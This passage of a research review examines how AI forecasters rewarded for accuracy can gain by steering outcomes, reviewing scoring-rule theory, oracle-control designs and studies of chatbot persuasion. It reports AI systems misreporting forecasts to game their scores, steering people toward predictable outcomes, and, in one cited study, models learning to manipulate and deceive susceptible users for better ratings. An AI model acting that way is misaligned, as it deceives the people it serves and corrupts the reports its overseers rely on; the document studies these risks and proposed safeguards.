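Any single experiment gives a lower bound on this power, because the platform might have had a stronger option. Twitter's prompts reduced the average number of offensive replies per user over six weeks from 6.2 to 5.8, so Twitter's power over that average was at least 0.4. Neither the ConvoWizard study nor Nextdoor's announcements provide a comparable estimate for how conversations end.

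## Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A forecaster can change how a conversation ends even if it has nothing to gain. Rewarding it for accuracy gives it an incentive to do so, because it can predict the outcome better by making the outcome more predictable.

Suppose two colleagues are deciding who will work over the holidays, and a program shows both of them its forecast p that they will quarrel. A high number puts them on their guard, so the probability of a quarrel becomes

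f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Only a forecast of 0.6 is still correct after the colleagues have seen it, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. The program can improve its expected score to 0.20 by being less honest and announcing that a quarrel is certain, which raises the probability of one to 0.8.

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability of the outcome. The first term measures the forecast's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A weather forecaster can't affect the second term, so they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. When the forecast influences the conversation, q is a function of the forecast, f(p), and the forecaster can lower the second term by announcing a number that moves q toward 0 or 1.

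| Forecast announced | Probability of a quarrel | Distance from the truth, squared | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecaster also scores better if the colleagues quarrel. After it announces 0.6, its squared error is 0.16 if they do and 0.36 if they don't. Treutlein and Hudson (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, compare this to a trader who owns many shares that pay out if some event happens. The trader may buy more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the shares they already own.

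The incentive doesn't always favor quarrels. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.4, but announcing 0 gets the best score and lowers the probability of a quarrel to 0.2. The colleagues would be better off, but only because a peaceful ending happened to be easier to make predictable.

The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies forecasts that pull the true probability toward themselves. If p* is the honest forecast and α is the strength of the pull, the forecast with the best Brier score is

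p = p* + α(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4α),

as long as α is below 0.5 and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p* = 0.6, the forecaster would announce 0.61 if α were 0.1, 0.65 if it were 0.25 and 0.80 if it were 0.4. At 0.5, as in the example, it goes all the way to 1.

### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem for proper scoring rules in general. Their forecaster knows how each announcement would change the probabilities of the outcomes, and chooses the announcement with the best expected score. The person paying for the forecast doesn't know this relationship, which is called the response function f. A forecast counts as honest if it is a fixed point of f, meaning that the probabilities after it is announced match the ones it states.

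They prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast barely reduces its accuracy, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. But the outcome's probability changes in proportion to the exaggeration. In the example, moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.0025 to the penalty for inaccuracy and subtracts 0.0125 from the penalty for unpredictability.

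Honesty can be optimal if the forecaster has no stake in the outcome, as when it forecasts exactly 0.5 under the Brier score, or if its influence happens to be zero at the fixed point. For a smooth response function drawn at random from a broad class, such a coincidence has probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

The error does have a limit:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ_p.

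On the left is the distance between the announced forecast and the resulting probability. On the right, Df(p) is the slope of the response function, which measures influence, g(p) measures the forecaster's stake in the outcome, and γ_p measures how steeply the score penalizes misreporting. In words, the error is at most influence times stake, divided by the penalty. For a yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score, this becomes

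|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of f. In the example, the limit for a forecast of 1.0 is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.20.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated response functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. The functions were artificial and linear, so this result is weak evidence of how people would react to a real forecast.

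If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. The rule has to keep the penalty for misreporting large relative to the stake, and it can do this if both grow exponentially with the announced probability. In the example, one such rule lowers the best announcement from 1.0 to 0.62, and the probability of a quarrel is then 0.61.

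That rule penalizes a small misreport about 150 times as heavily at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a strong guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and they warn that a model trained with such a rule could be much worse at estimating some probabilities than others.

With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can guarantee an arbitrarily small error for a given limit on the forecaster's influence. When that influence is weak, the possible error is at least proportional to it. This matters for conversations because they often have more than two possible endings. For example, the Wikipedia administrator who expected an angry editor to "rage quit" would want separate probabilities for an attack, a departure and a peaceful ending.

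Requiring honesty also doesn't determine which honest forecast the forecaster will choose. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the actual probability will match the forecast. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better, so an honest forecaster would avoid 0.6 but have no preference between 0.1 and 0.9. If it didn't have to be honest, it would do best by forecasting a run with probability 1, which would make the actual probability 0.946 and the expected score 0.054.

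### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski made the argument informally in 2019 in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a system designed to forecast as accurately as possible. Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, quotes the story's main worries. One is that people act on the system's forecasts, so stocks rise when it predicts they will. Another is that a system that minimizes its errors would favor an outcome it could predict reliably, even a horrible one.

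Sempere also looks for real cases, mostly among people. In one, an unknown firm published a poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator. On PredictIt, a site where people bet on politics, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Screenshots linked the poll to PredictIt users, who could have profited from the drop, although the person who shared the screenshots thought the main motive was trolling. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running, and the poll may have influenced that decision.

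### Why ordinary training may not create the incentive

These arguments assume a forecaster that chooses what to announce based on the score it expects, and most language models don't learn to forecast that way. A model trained on old logs gets no reward for affecting conversations, because those conversations ended before it made any forecasts. Exaggerating the risk of a quarrel would worsen its score.

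Even training on live conversations doesn't necessarily reward steering. Ordinary training fits forecasts to recorded outcomes without accounting for how the forecasts affected them, so with repeated retraining the quarrel forecast would settle at the fixed point, 0.6.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain this with calculus. When the announced forecast rises slightly, the expected Brier score changes at the rate

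2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first term is the effect of moving the forecast closer to or further from the truth, and the second is the effect of the forecast changing the outcome. At p = 0.8, they are 0.2 and −0.3. Their sum is negative, so minimizing the loss using both terms would raise the forecast. Ordinary training uses only the first term, which is positive, so it lowers the forecast. Leaving out the second term is called a stop-gradient.

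Treutlein and Hudson also point out that some training methods restore the second term. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, try different answers and reinforce the ones that score well. On live conversations, such a method would reinforce a forecast of 1.0 over 0.6 because it scores better, even if nobody had told the model that people react to forecasts. Sicilia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to write percentages, but only on recorded conversations, so the models couldn't earn a reward by influencing the outcome.

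It is also unclear how a model trained on logs will behave once people read its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein note in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the training data contain no cases in which a forecast affected the outcome. A model that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore fit the data equally well.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that a forecaster would by default treat itself as another object in the world, with no special awareness that its own forecast is the one people will read. In the comments, Evan Hubinger replies that training favors simple models, and a model that already has the machinery for making forecasts could reuse it to predict its own behavior, which would link its picture of itself to what it does. Lukas Finnveden expects training to favor self-fulfilling forecasts if the forecasts affect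 the data used to score them, but probably not if the model learns only from data its forecasts haven't affected and then stops learning.

Demski adds that steering can develop even when the forecaster isn't searching for ways to steer. Suppose someone often asks a system what they will do, and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behavior becomes more regular, the system learns the regularities, and its next predictions are even easier to follow. The person becomes more predictable without intending to, and without the training method being designed to make them so.

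### Four ways the incentive could return

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a model could start to use its influence even if its developers never deliberately train it to. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the quarrel forecast. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model slightly to reduce its errors.

| Pathway | What it could look like |
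|---|---|
| The model searches for the forecast with the best expected score | Before answering, it works out how the colleagues would react to each number |
| Something other than gradient descent selects models | A company tries several versions on live conversations and keeps the one with the best score |
| A model trained on old data behaves differently when it has influence | It learns from logs, then takes account of the fact that people will read its forecast |
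| Developers build powerful models without gradient-based training | They use an evolutionary method that rewards whatever scores well |

The second pathway needs the least sophisticated model. Suppose a company compares a version that always announces 0.6 with one that always announces 1.0, using 1,000 pairs of colleagues for each. The second version would have the better average score more than 99 percent of the time, although neither version models how its forecasts influence people. The company could catch the problem by checking calibration, because only 80 percent of the pairs given a forecast of 1.0 would quarrel. That check wouldn't help in the bank example, where forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly calibrated.

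Hudson argues for these pathways but doesn't demonstrate any of them in a language model. The accuracy tests in earlier sections can't show whether they occur, because those tests used conversations that had already ended. A forecaster trained on logs whose forecasts are then shown to users, as in ConvoWizard, meets the conditions for the third pathway, but that isn't evidence that it exploits its influence.

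Researchers could look for such behavior by giving a model the same conversation twice, saying once that nobody will see the forecast and once that both speakers will. A change in the forecast wouldn't prove dishonesty, because an honest forecaster should also account for the speakers' reactions, so the researchers would need to measure those reactions separately. If the reactions matched those in the example, an honest public forecast would be 0.6 and a score-maximizing one would be 1.0.

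### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. After it answers, there is a small random chance that nobody will ever see the answer. In that case, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. The reward is

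R = I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

A hidden forecast can't influence anyone, so the oracle does best by reporting the probability of the outcome when nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a causal diagram. What happens after people read an answer can't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

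The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong for the people who read it. Suppose half of such pairs quarrel when they see no forecast. The oracle would announce a 50 percent chance of a quarrel, but 55 percent of the pairs who saw that forecast would quarrel.

Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, each company's profit was between 0 and 25. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6.

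The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Since each published prediction raised the profit by 30 percent, the mean squared error would settle at about 19, a typical miss of 4.4. For the company that would have made 6, the prediction that comes true when published is 10.5.

A forum could use this method by scoring forecasts only in the random 5 percent of discussions that, as suggested earlier, would get no warnings. But collecting 10,000 training examples would then take 200,000 discussions. The forum would also have to hide every forecast in a chosen discussion. If it hid the forecast after the third comment but showed the one after the fourth, the forecast it showed could affect how the discussion ended.

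Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about a similar leak, in which people who can't see one oracle's answer ask another the same question. Hudson and Treutlein add that two forecasters can undo the protection even if each hides its own scored forecasts. If Dana and Lee use different programs, Dana's may hide its forecast while Lee reads the forecast from his own. Each program must then predict a conversation that the other has influenced, and the only stable result may be a self-fulfilling forecast.

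Chan suggests auditing forecasters and fining them for inaccurate reports. In the quarrel example, a fine of five times the squared distance from 0.6 would lower the best announcement from 1.0 to 0.61. But the auditor would need to know that 0.6 was the right answer, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

### Forecasting the result of each possible action

A forecast often changes the outcome by changing what someone decides to do. The later version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. A forecast of exactly 70 percent scores best, because the patient then gets no extra care and will probably die, as predicted. A forum that sent in a moderator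 only when the predicted risk was above a certain level would create the same incentive.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. Each forecast takes the decision as given, so it can't change the outcome by changing that decision. But the forecaster can now lie about one option to make the other look better. If it says that extra care would raise the risk of death above 90 percent, the hospital withholds the care and never finds out that the forecast was false.

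Hudson recounts a numerical counterexample that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. To adapt it to the bicycle negotiation, suppose a friendly reply from Dana has a 50 percent chance of leading to a sale and a curt one has 25 percent. Her program forecasts the chance of a sale after each reply, and Dana sends the reply with the higher forecast. The program's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and higher scores are better.

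| Forecast for friendly reply | Forecast for curt reply | Reply sent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Friendly | −0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | Curt | −0.56 |

The program scores higher by lying about the friendly reply, because Dana then sends the curt one, whose result is easier to predict. Nobody scores the lie, because Dana never sends the friendly reply. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes this incentive for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which ones are good.

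One known solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen, so that any false forecast might lower the forecaster's score. Dana could probably risk sending a bad reply now and then, but a crisis counselor couldn't. Another solution is to let the forecaster choose the action and base its reward on how good the result is. This requires putting a value on every outcome, which is hard to do well.

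### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to give each forecaster its own score minus its rival's. With n forecasters, each one's score is

S_i = s(p_i) − (average of s(p_j) over the other n − 1 forecasters),

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. This is a zero-sum game, since one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. Making the outcome more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains from it.

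In Dana's case, suppose two programs forecast how both replies will turn out, and Dana uses the higher forecast for each. If both programs are honest, each has an expected score of zero. If one lowers its forecast for the friendly reply to 0.20, Dana still sends that reply because the other program forecasts 0.50. The program that lowered its forecast then has an expected ordinary score of −0.92, while the other has −0.69, so it loses by about 0.22.

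If both programs give this false forecast, Dana sends the curt reply and they tie. But either program could then switch to 0.50. Dana would send the friendly reply, and that program would win by 0.22. Overstating a bad option also fails. If one program gives the curt reply a 90 percent chance of success, Dana sends it and that program loses to an honest rival. Hudson proves more generally that whenever false forecasts would lead to the wrong choice, at least one forecaster can raise its score by forecasting honestly, so the false forecasts aren't an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that zero-sum rules are the only symmetric rules that can guarantee this.

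Competition would also help in the quarrel example, where there is no decision-maker. Suppose the colleagues see the average of two programs' forecasts, and one program announces 0.6. If the other announces p, its expected squared error is 0.5(p − 0.6)² higher than its rival's, so it does best by also announcing 0.6. But in the bank example, two forecasters could agree on 0.9 as easily as on 0.1, because competition removes the reward for choosing a more predictable outcome but doesn't reward choosing a better one.

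Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. One randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and others learned to forecast them. A simulated decision-maker mostly chose actions with favorable forecasts. To create a strong incentive to steer, Hudson left out the stop-gradient, so training took account of how each forecast affected the choice.

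Without competition, the forecasters became very accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate about the actions overall, because they learned to push the decision-maker toward predictable ones. The decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with forecasters that had already learned to manipulate. Training two slightly different versions against each other removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than taking away the incentive did.

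The experiment shows that the method can work under strong pressure, but it used small networks rather than language models and involved no conversations. The proof also assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one program knows much more than its rival about how Lee reacts to curt replies, it will probably win whenever Dana sends one, so it has an incentive to steer her toward doing so. In Hudson's experiments, forecasters with slightly different predictions stayed honest, but Hudson says the theory still needs to be extended to forecasters with different information.

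Even in equilibrium, the forecast is guaranteed to be honest only for the action the decision-maker takes. Forecasts for the other actions don't affect the score, so Dana shouldn't rely on them to learn how much worse the curt reply would have been.

The possible actions in a conversation are also hard to list. "Send a friendly reply" covers thousands of possible messages, and a forecast could still affect which one Dana writes. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 specific replies would take about ten comparisons. But the forecasts depend only on Dana's choice. If Lee sees them too, they can change the outcome by influencing him, whichever reply Dana sends.

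## When the forecaster is also the speaker

Suppose Dana stops writing her own messages and lets a program send whichever reply has the highest forecast chance of a sale. A model that predicts reactions well might then have leverage over the people it talks to. This worry depends on four claims:

1. The model can predict how people react to what someone has already said.
2. It can predict how they would react to replies that nobody has sent.
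3. It uses those predictions to choose its replies.
4. Its goal departs from the interests of the person it is talking to.

If any of these is false, the model may still be persuasive or even harmful, but not because it forecasts well and uses that skill against people.

The evidence that models can predict reactions to past messages is solid but modest. For example, the models that Shen and colleagues tested estimated how far people's beliefs had moved, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The other three claims need different evidence, because the models in those tests only read conversations.

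### Predicting reactions to unsent replies

Logs contain no reactions to unsent replies, so researchers have to study live conversations. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a persuader can plan around a listener's reactions. It uses a game in which the persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. If the target learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal.

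In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its preferences and information, so rhetoric had no effect on it. When OpenAI's o3 could see the target's preferences and information, it succeeded in 65 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for human persuaders. When it had to find these out by asking, it succeeded in only 6 percent, no better than chance, while people succeeded in 29 percent. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

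The researchers then replaced the program with people in the same role. o3 won over 51 percent of them without seeing their preferences, compared with 34 percent for human persuaders. People may have volunteered more about what they wanted than the program did, or responded to rhetoric that it ignored. In a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs, o3 again did better than human persuaders, but its lead was statistically significant only when persuaders had information about the target.

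The 51 percent comes from just 43 games, and models released since o3 may be better at asking questions. But the results suggest that a model can persuade people without planning around what they know and want. A chatbot with a low forecasting score could therefore still be persuasive enough to do harm.

### From a forecast to a reply

A program can score its draft replies by simulating how the conversation might continue after each one. It can then send the highest-scoring reply, or its developers can train a model to write more replies like it.

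Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, used this method to train a chatbot that helps people write documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. The reward for a reply m is

reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated future),

where R combines success at the task, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. GPT-4o-mini played the user.

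In one example, a user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the code immediately but also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the finished code higher. The reward based on simulated futures was higher for the questions, because they led to a program that worked.

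With simulated users, the best version of CollabLLM solved 16.5 percent of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 percent for the same base model when a prompt merely encouraged it to ask questions. Wu and colleagues also had 201 real people each write a document with one of three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the untrained model. This is good evidence that training on simulated users can help real ones. But none of the three assistants had learned from immediate rewards alone, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead.

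Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Preference Tree Optimization*, though without real users. They trained Llama 2 7B for motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-3.5 played patients who wanted to stop smoking or lose weight, and also judged the sessions. At each turn, the program compared several replies, either as they stood or after simulating five more steps. The researchers then trained the counselor to prefer the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process seven times.

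The untrained model averaged 3.45. The best counselor trained without look-ahead scored 3.78, and the best trained with it scored 3.98. The difference between the two trained models wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the look-ahead version scored higher in all seven rounds. Look-ahead therefore probably improved GPT-3.5's ratings, but this doesn't establish that it would help a real smoker.

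The same approach works when the goal is persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a small Llama model for moving a simulated listener's opinion. Training made it significantly more persuasive, including to other simulated listeners. The 45 people in the study only checked whether the listener's reactions were reasonable, so the study didn't test whether the model could persuade people.

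The closest evidence on real people's opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change. In new conversations about British politics, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

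For open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The small Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an ordinary version of GPT-4o. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations, without choosing among replies, had no significant effect.

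So models can predict reactions to unsent replies well enough to influence people, at least a little. The method also reduced the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Training had rewarded the forecaster for predicting changes of belief, whether or not the claims behind them were true.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a chatbot uses forecasts. CollabLLM and the counselor needed simulated conversations only during training, and afterward they reply directly. A company could therefore truthfully say that such a chatbot makes no forecasts, even though forecasts shaped what it learned to say.

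### When the best-looking reply is no better

Choosing the reply with the highest forecast can make a program look more influential than it is. Suppose Dana's program drafts three replies, and each has a 40 percent chance of leading to a sale. Its forecasts are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It might forecast 36, 41 and 52 percent, and send the third reply.

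The largest of three such errors averages 0.846 standard deviations, or about 0.085, so the chosen reply will have an average forecast of 0.485. It looks better than the others only because its forecast has the most optimistic error, and Lee will still buy only 40 percent of the time.

If the replies really differ, part of the gain is real. Let s be the standard deviation of their true success rates, e the standard deviation of the forecast errors, and c_n the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If the success rates are also roughly normally distributed, the best-looking reply appears better than an average one by

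c_n × √(s² + e²),

and only a share s² / (s² + e²) of this is real. With s = 0.05 and e = 0.10, the share is one fifth. The table shows the gains in the probability of a sale.

| Replies drafted | Apparent gain, replies equally good | Apparent gain, replies differ | Real gain, replies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.019 |
| 12 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.042 |

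The real gain also equals c_n × r × s, where r is the correlation between the forecasts and the true success rates of the possible replies. A program therefore gains little if it can't rank the replies, or if they would all have much the same effect. The second condition may explain the small gain with the extensively trained models in the 2025 political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models wrote more consistent replies, which left the forecaster less to choose from.

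The correlation r also differs from the accuracy that most forecasting tests measure, which is how well a model can tell conversations that will end well from those that won't. A forecaster could do this perfectly by noticing which buyers are keen, without knowing which message would persuade a hesitant one.

Making a fresh forecast for the chosen reply would remove the random part of the exaggeration, but not an error that the model makes every time, such as one caused by simulated users who are too polite. To measure the actual gain, researchers would have to send some real people the reply with the best forecast and others a reply chosen at random.

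### How persuasive chatbots are

Chatbots have become very persuasive, whether or not forecasting plays a role. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found that GPT-4 and human partners changed people's opinions about equally often in a Hebrew-language study. More recent models do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the frontier models tested were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

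*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test against people, in which chatbots and human persuaders argued for the same positions on British policy. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI systems were still clearly more persuasive. The table shows, on a 100-point scale, how much further the AI systems moved opinions than each group of people did.

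| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 4.1 |

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. After talking to a chatbot or a canvasser, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the chatbot gave about 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

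The chatbots' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they can say. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a chatbot write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups and chatbots in the study, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion.

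The 2025 experiments also tested personalization by giving the chatbot or the forecaster information such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. This added only 0.4 points on average, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by predicting how each listener will react. However, a model can adapt to a person's messages without a profile, so the small effect doesn't rule out some tailoring.

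When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

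In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss the topic in question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead built a chatbot that brought up the topic only when it fitted naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The participants were 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They had four weeks to get used to the chatbot before it began arguing covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

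Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points among other participants, who had used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks before it.

One reason for the difference is that the topic rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 percent of the covert group never saw a mention.

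Limited exposure can't explain the whole difference, though. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If that came entirely from the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.057, or a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A few passing remarks apparently persuade less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

The comparison also favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. If the conversation's effect faded as quickly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of it would be gone within a year.

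A chatbot can change people's opinions without revealing that it is trying to. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a positive view with some of them and a balanced one with others. The positive slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The covert campaign for or against basic income had such a small effect at least partly because it relied on users to raise a subject they seldom discussed.

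That limit doesn't protect Lee, because every message between him and Dana's program is about the sale. It also doesn't protect users from a chatbot that tries to keep them talking or sell them a subscription. The study is reassuring about covert political persuasion in ordinary chats, but much less so about goals that a chatbot can pursue in any conversation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A program could influence Lee by giving him good reasons to buy the bicycle. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence that people can weigh for themselves, from manipulation, which tries to bypass their reasoning. By this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds.

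The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, for some of these participants, instructions to use manipulative tactics. Other participants only read cards with a similar slant. The model changed beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. This fits the weak link between tactics and belief change that Shen and colleagues found.

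Counts of persuasion techniques also depend heavily on which techniques researchers include. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for such techniques in 7,657 chatbot messages from simulated conversations, mainly ones where users had asked for information or advice. They found at least one technique in all but three of them, compared with 63 percent of human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

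This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69 percent of the chatbot messages, and people who ask for advice usually want reasons. The audit shows that chatbots routinely argue for their suggestions without being told to persuade. It didn't measure whether the messages influenced anyone, and it doesn't show that chatbots choose their arguments by predicting people's reactions or have goals that conflict with their users' interests.

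### Do better forecasters have more influence?

No study appears to have directly tested whether a model's skill at forecasting reactions determines how much it influences people. The 2025 political experiments come closest, but they mainly compared replies chosen by forecast with replies that weren't, and didn't compare accurate forecasters with inaccurate ones.

Comparing different chatbots wouldn't settle the question either, because a larger model might both forecast better and know more facts, and the facts could be what makes it persuasive. Moore and colleagues' game is another reason for caution, since o3 persuaded people well even though it did badly when success depended on finding out what the listener knew and wanted.

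A better experiment would have one chatbot write 12 replies at every turn and vary only how a program chooses among them. The program could choose at random in some conversations, with a weak forecaster in others and with a strong one in the rest. Researchers would first randomly assign replies to real people to measure how well each forecaster ranks replies to the same message. If the formula above is right, doubling the correlation r should roughly double the gain over random choice. The experiment should also track the accuracy of the chosen replies, since a better forecaster of belief change might just be better at finding convincing falsehoods.

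### Where a conflicting goal could come from

The simplest source of a conflicting goal is the person or company that runs the chatbot. Dana's program tries to sell the bicycle because Dana told it to. Velez and colleagues give a more public example from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place. A chatbot that predicted which conversations offered a natural opening would be harder to catch, though Velez and colleagues' results suggest it would also have few chances.

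Training can also create a conflicting goal, even if nobody intends it. Rewarding accurate forecasts can favor replies that make people more predictable. Rewarding approval, such as a thumbs-up, favors whatever people like when they rate it, which can differ from what helps them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in situations such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

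Developers might miss this because it can barely change the overall approval rate. Suppose 70 percent of users approve of honest answers, and 2 percent of users are susceptible to flattery. If a model flatters only that 2 percent and 95 percent of them approve, its overall approval rate rises from 70 to 70.5 percent. That increase is unlikely to look suspicious, but training would still reinforce the flattery. This is the clearest demonstration of how a model could use predictions of people's reactions to influence them, because its advantage depends on recognizing who will respond to what. Since the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

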